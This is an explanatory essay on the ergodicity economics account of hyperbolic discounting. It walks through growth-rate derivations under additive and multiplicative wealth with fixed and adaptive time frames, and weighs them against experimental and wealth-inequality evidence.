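# Deriving hyperbolic discounting from the growth of wealth: the ergodicity economics model

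## What is hyperbolic discounting, and why look to growth rates for an explanation?

Discounting means valuing a payment less the later it comes. Most people would rather have $100 today than $100 in a year, and many would accept somewhat less than $100 to avoid the wait. Economists and psychologists describe this with a discount function, which gives the factor that a later payment is multiplied by to get the earlier payment a person considers equally good. If someone is indifferent between $80 today and $100 in a year, their discount function for a one-year wait is 0.8.

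Exponential discounting takes the same percentage off a payment for every further year of waiting, and economists have long treated it as the rational way to discount. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies a payment by 1/(1 + kt), where t is the wait and k is a constant that sets the steepness, so each further year takes off a smaller percentage than the year before. The hyperbola fits people's choices in experiments better, and many economists attribute this to weak self-control. *Microfoundations of Discounting* (Adamou, Berman and colleagues, *Decision Analysis*, 2021) proposes a different explanation. It models a person who has no such weakness, faces no risk, and picks the payment that makes her wealth grow faster. In some circumstances, this rule leads her to discount hyperbolically.

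### Why a constant rate became the standard

Paul Samuelson gave exponential discounting its standard form in 1937, in a five-page article on the measurement of utility. Earlier writers had given many reasons for favouring the present. John Rae, the Scottish economist who opened the subject in 1834, wrote about the uncertainty of life, the appeal of immediate pleasure, the capacity for self-restraint and the wish to leave something to others. Samuelson condensed all of these into one number, the discount rate. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) stress that Samuelson himself called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of discounted utilities, and that he disavowed any connection with welfare. Economists adopted the model almost at once, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest.

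Samuelson discounted utility, the wellbeing a person gets from consumption. Discounting payments of money exponentially has two usual justifications.

One argument is that an earlier payment can be reinvested. Suppose a bank pays a riskless interest rate r, compounded continuously, and let D be the delay between an earlier payment A and a later payment B. Then A grows to A·e^(rD) by the later date. The two options are equally good when A·e^(rD) = B, so the earlier equivalent of B is B·e^(–rD). At 5 percent a year, $150 is worth $142.68 one year earlier.

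The other argument rests on risk. Suppose the payment has the same small chance of falling through in every short stretch of time, at a rate λ (the debtor defaults, or a rival raids the food store). The chance that the payment survives a delay D is e^(–λD), so the expected payment is B·e^(–λD). This is the same curve, with a rate of loss replacing the rate of interest.

Neither argument makes exponential discounting a requirement of reason in general. It acquired that status from a result that Robert Strotz published in 1955. Strotz asked when a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will go on confirming it, and found that only a constant discount rate guarantees this. This property, called time consistency, means keeping the same ranking of dated payments when only the date of decision changes. In *Measuring Time Preferences*, Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016) add the condition that the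 discount function depends only on how far off a payment is, and not on the calendar date or the person's age. Under that condition, anyone whose discount rate is not constant can make a plan and then abandon it without having learned anything new.

### Preference reversal

A preference reversal is a switch from the larger, later payment to the smaller, earlier one as both draw nearer. For example, a person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per year might choose between $100 and $150 paid one year later. If the $100 is available now, she values it at $100 and the $150 at 150/(1 + 1) = $75, so she takes the $100. If both payments are five years further away, she values the $100 at 100/6, about $16.70, and the $150 at 150/7, about $21.40, so she prefers to wait for the $150. If her discount function stays the same as the years pass, she will keep that preference for four years, be indifferent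 when the $100 is exactly one year away, and then prefer the $100.

The table sets this beside an exponential discounter with a rate of 30 percent a year.

| Years until the $100 | $100, hyperbolic | $150, hyperbolic | $100, exponential | $150, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7 | 21.4 | 22.3 | 24.8 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 82.3 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 111.1 |

The exponential discounter always values the $150 at 1.11 times the $100. Let H be the horizon, the time from the decision to the earlier payment. The later payment's present value divided by the earlier one's is B·e^(–r(H+D)) / A·e^(–rH), where H cancels to leave (B/A)·e^(–rD). Bringing both payments closer therefore raises both values by the same percentage and cannot change their order. This is true at any discount rate, since below about 40.5 percent a year this person always waits for the $150, and above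 it she always takes the $100. With the hyperbola, the horizon does not cancel. The hyperbola declines at a rate of k/(1 + kt), which is 100 percent a year for an immediate payment and about 17 percent for one five years off, so the extra year lowers the value of the $150 much more when that year starts now than when it starts in five years.

People seem to discount more steeply over short waits. In 1981 Richard Thaler asked subjects how much money they would want in a month, a year or ten years instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. Frederick and colleagues also cite several studies in which a hyperbola fits such answers better than an exponential curve, and others that find preference reversals in both humans and pigeons. For example, a typical human subject prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days,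 yet prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow.

The evidence that discount rates fall with delay is mixed. When Frederick and colleagues excluded studies with average horizons of a year or less, they found no evidence in the rest that rates keep falling. Daniel Read found in 2001 that people discount more over two years when asked about three eight-month periods separately than when asked about the two years as a whole, and that the rates for the three periods were about equal. Part of the apparent decline may therefore come from how finely the questions divide the time.

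The usual experiment also does not test whether people actually change their minds. The human and animal studies that Frederick and colleagues list compare near and distant pairs of rewards, but they do not bring the same subject back thirty days later to choose again between the same two payments. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* emphasizes this limitation. A person who would wait an extra week for $120 a year from now, but not today, has not contradicted herself as long as she still waits when the year is up. Inferring a reversal from answers given on one day requires assuming that her attitude to waiting will be the same next year, and in the few studies that asked people twice, a substantial number did not meet that condition.

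### Bias, risk or rate

The most familiar explanation of hyperbolic discounting in behavioural economics is a problem of self-control. In the version that David Laibson made popular in 1997, a person gives full weight to the present and multiplies everything later by an extra factor β, smaller than one, on top of ordinary exponential discounting. With β = 0.5 and no other discounting, she prefers $100 now to $150 in a year, because the $150 is worth only $75 to her today. If both payments are delayed by five years, she prefers the $150, because the two are now worth $50 and $75. George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had proposed a smoother function in 1992, a generalised hyperbola with two parameters. On the self-control view, a person's preferences today conflict with those she will have next year, and if she knows this she may pay to restrict her later choices. Cohen and colleagues note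 that some people do this, which supports the theory. But the theory doesn't explain where the curve comes from. Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler (2014), in *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, object that a discount function chosen because it fits the data leaves open why animals discount in that way, and why a particular animal discounts as steeply as it does.

Others have kept the rational agent and made the risk more complicated. Peter Sozou supposed in 1998 that a person does not know the hazard rate λ and must average over its possible values. If her beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average of the curves e^(–λt) is exactly 1/(1 + kt). A promise that has lasted a long time was probably a safe one, so each additional year adds less risk than the one before.

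This produces the hyperbola, but it does not by itself produce preference reversals. Suppose that k = 1, that the same hazard threatens both payments, and that five years pass with both promises intact. The person has now learned that the hazard is probably low. Her k has fallen to 1/6, so the $150 a year away is worth about $129 to her, and she still prefers it to $100 in hand. In 2005, Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin instead kept the hazard constant and allowed for the chance that a payment arrives early, and their version does produce reversals.

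Adamou and colleagues have a more basic complaint about this family of models, which is that experimenters ask people about guaranteed payments on fixed dates, and the modeller then adds a risk with just the form needed to produce hyperbolic discounting. They accept that such risk explains a good deal where it is real, as when a predator passes up small prey and may then catch nothing. The complaint seems fair as a description of how the problem is worded, but it is weaker as a claim about the subjects, who may not believe that money promised for next year is guaranteed just because an experimenter says so.

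The 2020 preprint develops an idea from the study of foraging. Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka proposed in 1966 that animals forage to maximize their energy intake per unit of time, and C. S. Holling's 1959 predation model already contained the main elements. Suppose an animal gets a reward r after a wait t, then must wait a fixed interval T before starting again. If it always makes the same choice, its long-run rate of intake is r/(T + t), which equals (1/T) · r/(1 + t/T). Since 1/T is the same for every option, the animal ranks rewards exactly as a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1/T would. In the dollar example, with T = one year, the choices bring in $100 or $75 per year when the smaller payment is immediate, and $16.70 or $21.40 per year when it is five years off. These are the same figures as before, but here they are rates of income and involve no discounting.

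The biologist Alex Kacelnik used this reasoning in 1997 to explain preference reversal, but the laboratory evidence for it is mixed. In experiments that held the total length of each trial constant, an animal maximising its long-run intake should always have taken the larger reward, and animals often did not. Behavioural ecologists responded with a simpler rule, in which the animal compares r/t and ignores the time after the reward. Namboodiri and colleagues point out that this rule fits the foraging data better but corresponds to an infinitely large k, while every discounting experiment has measured a finite one.

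Adamou and colleagues extend the principle from the animal's food to a person's wealth. They allow that wealth to earn interest and consider whether taking the earlier payment lets the person make her next choice sooner.

### Ergodicity economics

Their paper is part of ergodicity economics, a research programme that Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory and one of the paper's four authors, has developed since about 2006. The name comes from statistical physics. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) call a quantity ergodic if its expected value does not change over time and its average along a single history approaches that value in the long run. One can then learn what will happen to one individual by averaging over many, but wealth is generally not ergodic.

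Their illustration is a coin toss in which heads raises a player's wealth by 50 percent and tails cuts it by 40 percent. Starting from $1, the expected wealth after one toss is half of $1.50 plus half of $0.60, or $1.05. It keeps growing by 5 percent per round and reaches about $131 after a hundred rounds. But a player who sees as many heads as tails multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5 percent per round, and after a hundred rounds she has half a cent. The $131 is an average over all possible players. A very small number of extremely lucky players pull it up, while almost everyone who keeps playing loses nearly everything. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Peters is a professor, the same gamble opens the field's first textbook, which he and Alexander Adamou published in June 2025.

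Peters and Gell-Mann therefore propose that a rational person should choose whatever makes her wealth grow fastest over time, though some decision theorists reject this. What counts as growth depends on the wealth dynamics, the rule by which wealth changes. If a player won a fixed 50 cents or lost a fixed 40 cents on each toss, she would gain about 5 cents per toss over many tosses, so the expected value would be a good guide. When gains and losses are percentages of her current wealth, she has to look at the percentage growth rate instead.

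The discounting model uses this criterion, but it involves no chance. Both payments are certain in amount and date, so each option leads to exactly one future, and a time average cannot differ from an average over possible futures. The derivation therefore doesn't depend on the distinction between these averages that gives ergodicity economics its name. A reader can think Peters is wrong about expected values and still accept the algebra, while someone convinced by the coin toss has so far no reason to believe that people choose between dated payments by comparing growth rates. The hyperbolic result owes more to Holling's work on predators than to Peters's work on gambles, and Adamou and colleagues trace it back to the foraging literature.

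Their contribution starts with the observation that the standard question, "Would you prefer $100 tomorrow or $200 in a month?", does not contain enough information to compute a growth rate. The growth rate also depends on whether the person's wealth grows by fixed amounts or in proportion to itself, and on the period over which growth is measured. Depending on these conditions, the same rule yields no discounting, exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting or a mixture of the last two.

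## How does maximising the growth rate of wealth produce four forms of discounting?

Adamou and colleagues model a person with wealth W who must choose between two certain payments, A, which arrives after a horizon H, and the larger B, which arrives a delay D later. She takes the one that makes her wealth grow faster, so her discount function is the ratio A/B at which the two growth rates are equal.

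Suppose she can have $1,000 in one year or $2,500 in two, so H and D are both one year. In the cases where her wealth earns interest, the rate r is 3 percent a year.

Her rule meets the usual formal requirements for a rational preference. She can rank any two payments, and her rankings never run in a circle. Adamou and colleagues prove the second property for each version of the model, but only for choices made on a single date. The derivations come from their January 2020 preprint. The abstract of the published paper (August 2021) lists the same four results in nearly the same words. The published paper keeps the preprint's nineteen references and adds eleven, including Read's 2001 study of divided delays.

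### Wealth dynamics and time frame

One of the two facts missing from the offer is how her wealth changes. If she saves a fixed amount from her wages and earns almost nothing on her savings, her wealth dynamics are additive, and she measures growth in dollars per year:

growth rate = (final wealth – initial wealth) / time

If her wealth sits in investments that pay in proportion to their value, her dynamics are multiplicative, and she measures growth as a percentage, using natural logarithms:

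growth rate = (ln final wealth – ln initial wealth) / time

Peters's *What's a growth rate, really?* explains that the right formula for a growth rate gives the same number whenever it is applied. If someone starts with $10,000 and saves $5,000 a year, the additive formula gives $5,000 in every year. The logarithmic formula gives 41 percent in the first year and 29 percent in the second, even though her saving hasn't changed. Other kinds of growth need other formulas. If wealth grew with the square of time, for example, the right formula would be the yearly change in the square root of wealth. The model could therefore produce more than four forms of discounting.

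The other missing fact is the time frame, the period over which she measures growth. Adamou and colleagues illustrate it with two workers.

Denise is a day labourer who chooses a job every evening for the next day. The jobs differ in pay and length, but each takes less than a day and she can do only one. A short job pays her earlier, but she still chooses her next job the following evening. Her time frame is therefore fixed, and she measures growth over the same period for both options. The model sets this period to H + D, the time until the later payment.

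Fiona is a freelancer whose projects last from a few days to many months. She works on one at a time, collects her fee when she finishes, and can then start another. Her time frame is adaptive, so she calculates the growth rate of her wealth over H if she takes the earlier payment and over H + D if she takes the later one.

Combining the two kinds of dynamics with the two time frames gives these discount functions:

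| | Additive wealth | Multiplicative wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time frame | no discounting | e^(–rD) |
| Adaptive time frame | 1/(1 + D/H) | no general formula; e^(–rD)/(1 + D/H) for small payments |

### Fixed time frame

Suppose her wealth grows additively and she saves k dollars a year from other sources. By the date of the later payment she will have W + k(H + D) plus whichever payment she chose. Subtracting W and dividing by H + D gives growth rates of k + A/(H + D) and k + B/(H + D). Since k and the period are the same in both, the larger payment always gives the higher growth rate. In the example, the $1,000 adds $500 a year to her growth rate and the $2,500 adds $1,250.

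The length of the wait makes no difference. She would choose $1,001 in fifty years over $1,000 next week, because an earlier payment earns no interest and brings no other opportunity closer. Strictly speaking, she has no discount function here, because she always prefers a larger later payment. She is indifferent only when the payments are equal, which amounts to a discount factor of one.

With multiplicative wealth, the earlier payment earns interest while she would have been waiting for the later one. At the later date, she has one of two amounts:

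- W·e^(r(H+D)) + A·e^(rD), if she took the earlier payment
- W·e^(r(H+D)) + B, if she waited

She starts with the same wealth in both cases and measures growth over the same period, so the larger final amount means the higher growth rate. She takes the earlier payment if A·e^(rD) is greater than B, and is indifferent when A/B = e^(–rD), which is exponential discounting. In the example, the $1,000 grows to only $1,030 by the second year, so she waits for the $2,500. The earlier payment would be better only if she earned more than about 92 percent a year.

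The comparison no longer depends on her wealth or the horizon. Rich and poor people who earn the same interest rate make the same choice, and nobody reverses it as the payments draw nearer. The derivation restates the familiar reinvestment argument in terms of growth rates, so the model's new results all come from the adaptive time frame.

### Adaptive time frame with additive wealth

Fiona's growth rates are k + A/H and k + B/(H + D). Her other income cancels again, and she compares dollars per year of waiting. She is indifferent when A/H = B/(H + D), which gives

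A/B = H/(H + D) = 1/(1 + D/H).

This is a hyperbola in the delay, with 1/H in place of the constant k of ordinary hyperbolic discounting. Psychologists estimate k separately for each person, but in this model it depends only on H, the time until the earlier payment. Everyone in Fiona's position who faces the same offer should therefore discount equally steeply. If the earlier payment is a year away, k is 1 per year; if the payment is a week away, k is about 52 per year.

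Today the $1,000 brings in $1,000 a year and the $2,500 brings in $1,250 a year, so Fiona plans to wait. Six months later, with no change in the offer, the $1,000 is half a year away and the $2,500 a year and a half. The rates are now $2,000 and $1,667 a year, and she prefers the $1,000. Solving A/H = B/(H + D) for the horizon gives the point at which she switches:

H = D·A/(B – A) = 1,000/1,500 = 0.67 years.

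She therefore changes her choice when the $1,000 is eight months away. According to Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, any such switch requires the growth of the reward and the discount rate to change differently over time. Fiona's later payment is always 2.5 times the earlier one, but the discount for the extra year grows as H shrinks.

This hyperbola differs from the one experimenters usually fit, because they measure the delay from the moment of decision and keep k the same at every horizon. If the delay is measured from the decision, Fiona's rule gives each payment the weight 1/t, which *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (Berman and Kirstein, 2021) also uses as a form of hyperbolic discounting. This is the simpler of the two foraging rules, in which k is infinitely large. k takes the finite value 1/H because the model measures the delay from the earlier payment.

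### Adaptive time frame with multiplicative wealth

Now suppose that Fiona's wealth earns interest. If she takes the earlier payment, she measures growth up to its arrival, when she has W·e^(rH) + A. If she waits, she measures it up to the later date, when she has W·e^(r(H+D)) + B. The two growth rates are

- r + (1/H)·ln(1 + A/(W·e^(rH))) for the earlier payment
- r + (1/(H + D))·ln(1 + B/(W·e^(r(H+D)))) for the later one.

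Setting these equal gives no general formula for the discount function or the horizon at which she switches. If B is less than A·e^(rD), she always takes the earlier payment. If B is greater, she waits at long horizons and switches to the earlier payment at some shorter one.

Her choice now also depends on her wealth. The example has an exact solution because the later payment takes twice as long as the earlier one. Fiona is indifferent when B = 2A·e^r + A²/W, where r is here the interest for one year. The last column of the table gives this value of B for A = $1,000.

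| Wealth today | Growth rate with $1,000 in one year | Growth rate with $2,500 in two years | Two-year payment as good as $1,000 in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 111% | 90% | $4,061 |
| $2,277 | 38% | 38% | $2,500 |
| $5,500 | 19% | 21% | $2,243 |
| $100,000 | 4.0% | 4.2% | $2,071 |

She takes the $1,000 if her wealth is $500, but waits if it is above about $2,277. Adamou and colleagues call this the wealth effect and consider it consistent with evidence that wealthier people discount less steeply.

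This is because multiplicative growth depends on the factor by which a payment increases Fiona's wealth. If she has $500, the $1,000 and a year's interest multiply her wealth by 3.03. Repeating that growth in a second year would multiply it by 9.2 in total, whereas the $2,500 multiplies it by 6.1 over the two years. If she has $5,500, the $1,000 multiplies her wealth by 1.21 in a year, or by 1.47 over two years if she repeats that growth, and the $2,500 multiplies it by 1.52.

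The switch occurs only if the later payment exceeds A·e^(rD)·(H + D)/H, which is $2,061 in the example. If the offer were $2,000 in two years, she would take the $1,000 at any level of wealth.

At the other extreme, someone with almost no wealth takes the earlier payment, however large the later one is. If Fiona had only $1, she would choose $1,000 in one year over $1 million in two years. With a fixed time frame and the same interest rate, she would choose the $1 million.

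Each payment affects the growth rates only through its ratio to her wealth, so multiplying both payments by ten has the same effect as dividing her wealth by ten. She should therefore discount large sums more steeply than small ones. Tannira and Bettencourt list the opposite pattern among well-documented laboratory findings.

### Small payments and long delays

The formulas become simpler when both payments are small compared with her wealth. For a small number ε, ln(1 + ε) is approximately ε, so the growth rates are equal when

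A/(H·e^(rH)) = B/((H + D)·e^(r(H+D))).

Wealth cancels, and the discount function is approximately

A/B = e^(–rD)/(1 + D/H),

the exponential and hyperbolic functions multiplied together. With $1,000 and $2,500, a very rich Fiona switches when the earlier payment is 0.70 years away, slightly sooner than without interest. The approximation is rough for someone with $5,500, who switches at about 0.84 years.

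Adamou and colleagues describe this mixed form as close to hyperbolic at short delays and close to exponential at long ones. It is close to hyperbolic at short delays because e^(–rD) is nearly one when D is short. At long delays, it is close to exponential in its discount rate, the percentage by which the function falls per year of additional delay. This rate is r + 1/(H + D), which approaches r as D grows. The function itself stays well below the exponential, as this table shows for H = 1 year and r = 3 percent.

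| Delay in years | Hyperbolic | Exponential | Mixed | Discount rate of the mixed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.970 | 0.485 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.741 | 0.067 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.223 | 0.004 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.0005 | 4% |

At a delay of a hundred years, the mixed form has a discount rate only one percentage point above the interest rate, but it gives a payment about a hundredth of the weight that exponential discounting does, because the lower rate later does not restore the value lost to steep discounting in the early years. Adamou and colleagues plot the curves with an interest rate of 40 percent and a horizon of 0.65 years. After ten years, the exponential has fallen to 0.018 and the mixed form to 0.001, so the two curves seem to meet near zero on a graph.

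### Repeating the choice

When Fiona compares growth over one year with growth over two, she assumes that she can keep earning at the same rate after the earlier payment. Suppose her options are $1,000 in six months or $2,500 in eighteen. The first has the higher rate because three such projects in a row would bring in $3,000 by the time the $2,500 arrived. If she takes the $1,000 and then finds no more work, she ends up $1,500 poorer than if she had waited.

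Berman and Kirstein make this assumption explicit in a related model, where the amount of a payment is certain but its date is not. They assume that the person repeats the choice indefinitely, and define her growth rate as the total money she receives divided by the total time elapsed. If each $100 payment is equally likely to take one month or three, she receives one every two months on average and earns $50 a month. The average of the two possible rates, $100 and $33 a month, is $67, but she would not earn that much over many repetitions.

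With multiplicative wealth, a second payment of the same size is not enough to make taking the earlier payment the better choice. If Fiona starts with $500 and takes the $1,000, she has $1,515 after a year. Another $1,000 a year later would bring her to $2,561, less than the $3,031 she would have had by waiting for the $2,500. To end up with more than that, she needs a second payment of at least $1,470, and to keep growing at 111 percent a year she needs about $3,030. The advice to take the quick money when poor therefore assumes that her opportunities grow with her wealth. This assumption also explains the strange choice of the woman with $1. The $1,000 makes her about a thousand times richer, and the rule assumes she can do this again the following year.

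The assumption breaks down when the earlier payment is very close. In the additive case, $1,000 a month away has a growth rate of $12,000 a year, and $1,000 a day away has a rate of $365,000 a year. Fiona would choose $1,000 tomorrow over $365,000 paid one year later. As H approaches zero, the growth rate of the earlier payment grows without limit and exceeds that of any later payment. The model applies only when both payments are in the future, so it excludes the common experimental choice between money now and money later.

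Adamou and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic. Their growth rates describe what she would achieve by making the same choice repeatedly, and at a very short horizon she would have to repeat it faster than any real situation allows. To explain why people might still apply such a rule to a single choice, they cite Kacelnik's suggestion that it evolved for choices that recur.

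## Does the model describe how people discount?

The growth-rate rule predicts preference reversal, which experimenters find. But at short horizons it predicts far more impatience than people show, and it does not easily explain several other regularities in how people choose.

### The hyperbola that psychologists fit

Psychologists start their hyperbola at the moment of decision, so payment A is worth A/(1 + kH) today and payment B is worth B/(1 + k(H + D)). The two are equally good when

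A/B = (1 + kH)/(1 + k(H + D)).

Fiona, the freelancer, has additive wealth, so her ratio is H/(H + D). The psychologists' formula approaches this ratio as k grows without limit. The table shows the earlier payment that is as good as $100 paid one year later.

| Time until the earlier payment | Fitted hyperbola, k = 1 per year | Fiona's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $86 | $83 |
| 1 year | $67 | $50 |
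| 1 month | $52 | $8 |
| almost none | $50 | almost $0 |

The two columns nearly agree when both payments are years away, but most experiments use short horizons. Richard Thaler's subjects typically asked for $20 in a month to give up $15 now. Fiona's rule does not cover immediate payments, but she would ask for $450 in a month to give up $15 tomorrow.

Adamou and colleagues call the link between k and the horizon a testable prediction. Suppose an experimenter measures the delay from the earlier payment, as they do, and estimates the steepness of discounting at several horizons. Fiona's rule gives a steepness of 1/H, and the fitted hyperbola gives 1/(H + 1/k). If the experimenter plots one divided by the steepness against the horizon, both give straight lines with the same slope, but Fiona's starts at zero and the other starts at 1/k. An exponential discounter's line would be flat, because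 she discounts equally steeply at every horizon.

Daniel Read found that people discount more when a question divides the delay into parts, which is a problem for all four versions of the model. In Fiona's case, the discount factors for two successive delays are H/(H + D₁) and (H + D₁)/(H + D₁ + D₂). Their product is H/(H + D₁ + D₂), the factor for the whole delay, so dividing the delay should not change how much she discounts.

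### The time before the next choice

A small change to the model produces the psychologists' hyperbola. Suppose that after each payment Fiona needs a fixed time T to find her next project. She then compares A/(H + T) with B/(H + D + T), and is indifferent when

A/B = (H + T)/(H + D + T) = (1 + H/T)/(1 + (H + D)/T).

This is the fitted formula with k = 1/T, the same result that foraging theory gives for an animal. It also removes the absurd choices at very short horizons. If the gap T is a month, $1,000 today is worth as much to Fiona as $13,000 in a year. If T is a year, it is worth as much as $2,000 in a year. A longer gap makes her more patient because the extra wait is then a smaller part of the whole cycle. When offered $1,000 or $2,500 a year later, she originally switched to the $1,000 when it was eight months away. With a gap of two months she switches when it is six months away, and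 with a gap of more than eight months she never switches.

A single value of T still doesn't fit the data. Thaler's median answers for delays of a month, a year and ten years imply that T is about three months, five months and 21 months. For someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, T must be less than ten days. The ordinary hyperbola has the same problem, because fixing k is equivalent to fixing T.

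Experimenters can set T directly in animal experiments. Namboodiri and colleagues describe three experiments on monkeys that Tommy Blanchard and colleagues published in 2013. In the first, the monkeys chose the same way whether the wait after a reward depended on their choice or was random, so they had not learned which wait went with which option. In the second, they chose the larger reward more often when they got a small extra drink at the end of that wait. In the third, the wait was the same for both options, and the experimenters varied it from zero to ten seconds. How steeply the monkeys discounted clearly depended on the wait, as the formula predicts, but the value of T that best fitted their choices was always shorter than the real one. Namboodiri and colleagues doubt that a poor sense of time fully explains this, because animals judge intervals of this length quite accurately in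 other tasks. Earlier experiments had also found a weaker dependence on the wait.

Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, build a more general theory on the same idea. They let T stand for all the time an animal or person spends outside the pursuit in question, for each time she takes it up, and add the income she earns there at an average rate ρ. A reward r that takes a time t to obtain is then worth

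(r – ρt)/(1 + t/T)

in immediate reward. The denominator is the usual hyperbola. The term ρt is an opportunity cost, the income she gives up during the pursuit, and it rises in a straight line with the wait.

Animals do not follow this formula exactly. They are close to optimal when they can only accept or reject a single reward, but too impatient when they choose between a small early reward and a large late one. Sutlief and colleagues argue that animals correctly judge the rates of reward inside and outside the pursuit, but give too little weight to the time outside it. Suppose an animal can have 2 units of food after 2.5 seconds or 4.75 units after 8 seconds, and then spends ten seconds without food. Counting the full ten seconds, the smaller reward brings in 0.16 units a second and the larger one 0.26. If the animal counts less than 1.5 of those seconds, the smaller reward seems better.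 The error doesn't affect the choice to accept or reject a single reward, because that only requires comparing the two rates.

The study is purely theoretical, and Sutlief and colleagues chose this error because it matches a pattern they already knew. Testing their further predictions would give better evidence. For example, they predict that the size of a reward affects choices less than it would for an optimal chooser. An animal that earns nothing outside the pursuit, and completely ignores the time it spends outside it, ranks rewards by Fiona's original rule. That rule suits a freelancer who always has another project waiting, but for anyone with gaps between projects it is the most extreme form of the error they describe.

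### Large sums and losses

People generally discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Three of the four versions of the model predict that size makes no difference. The fourth, with multiplicative wealth and an adaptive time frame, predicts that people discount large sums more steeply, because payments count only relative to wealth. If Fiona's wealth is $5,500, this version predicts that she would wait two years for $2,500 rather than take $1,000 in one year. If both payments were 11 times larger, she would take the $11,000 in one year rather than wait two years for $27,500.

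The opportunity cost in Sutlief and colleagues' formula does produce the observed effect of size. If someone spends a year outside the pursuit and earns $200 in that time, $1,000 after a one-year pursuit is worth $400 to her, or 40 percent of its face value. For $10,000 the figure is 49 percent, because the lost income is a smaller share of the reward. But this works only if she loses that income while she waits. In most experiments on people, participants go on with their lives and jobs while they wait for the money. Sutlief and colleagues show that the opportunity cost then drops out of the formula, so the effect of size must disappear too. Their explanation therefore applies better to laboratory animals than to people answering questions about money.

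The model does better with losses, which people often discount less steeply than gains of the same size. If the multiplicative version with an adaptive time frame also applies to losses, then at a wealth of $5,500 and 3 percent interest, losing $1,000 in one year is as bad as losing $1,879 in two. The discount factor is 0.53, compared with 0.45 for a gain of $1,000. The factors differ because when wealth changes by the same percentage twice, the second change is smaller in dollars for a loss and larger for a gain.

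Tannira and Bettencourt explain the difference by dread, which makes a person worse off for as long as she is waiting for the loss. Dread also explains why some people accept a larger penalty to get it over with. No version of the growth-rate rule can explain this choice, since a larger and earlier loss always means slower growth.

### Differences between people

The model explains differences between people by their circumstances, not by how patient they are. Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020) collected the largest relevant dataset for *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*. They invited 27,613 Danes aged about 32 to 42 to an online experiment, and 3,620 completed it. Each participant repeatedly divided ten blocks of money, worth about $38 in total, between an earlier and a later date. The main measure of patience came from five choices between payment in eight weeks and payment in sixteen,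 where waiting increased a block's value by 5 to 25 percent.

If each block counts as a separate choice, the model with an adaptive time frame predicts that everyone, whatever their wealth, would take all the money early. The later payment takes twice as long to arrive, so people should wait only if it is at least twice as large, and no offer came close to that. With a fixed time frame and ordinary interest rates, the model predicts that everyone would wait every time, because even 5 percent for eight weeks amounts to about 32 percent a year. Of the participants, 19 percent postponed every block in all five choices, and the others varied widely.

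Adding a gap T before the next choice lets the model fit the patient group, but only if T is implausibly long. To accept 5 percent for waiting from week eight to week sixteen, a person would need a gap of 152 weeks, or nearly three years.

Epper and colleagues also compared these choices with similar ones between today and eight weeks. Under any hyperbola, people are more patient when both dates are further off, but the study found no difference on average. About a third of participants were equally patient in both cases, slightly fewer were less patient when the early date was today, and slightly more were less patient when it was eight weeks away. This counts against hyperbolic discounting over these periods, whatever its cause. The authors caution that their experiment is not ideal for detecting a special preference for the present, which appears more often when people schedule unpleasant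 tasks.

Behavioural economists object more broadly to experiments with money because the usual analysis assumes that people consume a payment on the day it arrives. Cohen and colleagues point out that only someone with no access to savings or credit, or with no thought for the future, would do so. Other people can spread their spending over time, so their preference for early money may reveal little about how much they value early enjoyment.

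Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Discounting Behavior*, add that a discount rate applies to utility, and that an extra dollar may bring less utility to someone who receives more. If utility is the square root of the payment, a person who is indifferent between $64 now and $100 in a year discounts the money by 36 percent but the utility by only 20 percent, from 10 to 8.

Adamou and colleagues avoid both problems because their model is about money. They regard this as an advantage, since ordinary payment experiments can then prove the model wrong. But it also means that if people put off unpleasant work for reasons unrelated to the growth of their wealth, the model cannot explain it.

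### Wealth and patience

The most patient third of the Danish participants ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in the wealth distribution than the least patient third, and this gap persisted from 2001 to 2015. The difference was about $33,000, or roughly half the median wealth of the population studied. Patience predicted a person's rank about as well as education, and half as well as parental wealth. Adamou and colleagues cite an earlier version of this study as consistent with their wealth effect, in which richer people are more willing to wait. They also cite a 1996 study by Leonard Green and colleagues, which found that people with higher incomes discounted less steeply. Green's study is weaker support, because income from other sources cancels out of the additive model, and in the multiplicative model it matters only if it has made the person wealthier.

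The Danish data do not fit the wealth effect well either. The stakes were less than a tenth of a percent of the median participant's wealth, and wealth cancels out of the model when payments are that small. The effect should also be strongest among people with little wealth, for whom a given payment is relatively large. Epper and colleagues found almost no association between patience and wealth at the bottom of the distribution, and an association about three times the average at the 95th percentile. Some people at the bottom had more debts than assets, so the model's logarithmic growth rate is undefined for them.

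Epper and colleagues favour the opposite explanation, that patient people save more and so become richer. When they controlled for some 70 other factors, including income, education and parental wealth, about three quarters of the association between patience and wealth remained. Among 2,548 older Danes, a crude measure of patience from a survey they had completed at ages 18 to 21 also predicted their wealth about three decades later, which is hard to explain if wealth produces patience. Epper and colleagues call the evidence for the saving explanation suggestive, since researchers can't assign patience at random.

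Poor people may also take early money because they cannot borrow. A person who can borrow at low interest can wait for a return of 32 percent a year and take out a loan if she needs cash in the meantime, but someone without credit may need the money for rent. Among participants with few liquid assets, the association between patience and wealth was small and statistically insignificant. Among the others it was strong, and it remained after controlling for the interest rate each person faced. Credit therefore explains part of the pattern among those with few liquid assets, but not the association as a whole. Tannira and Bettencourt propose that poor people may discount steeply because they face greater hazards or have to secure a minimum to live on. Either condition could make it sensible to take the early payment, but neither involves comparing growth rates.

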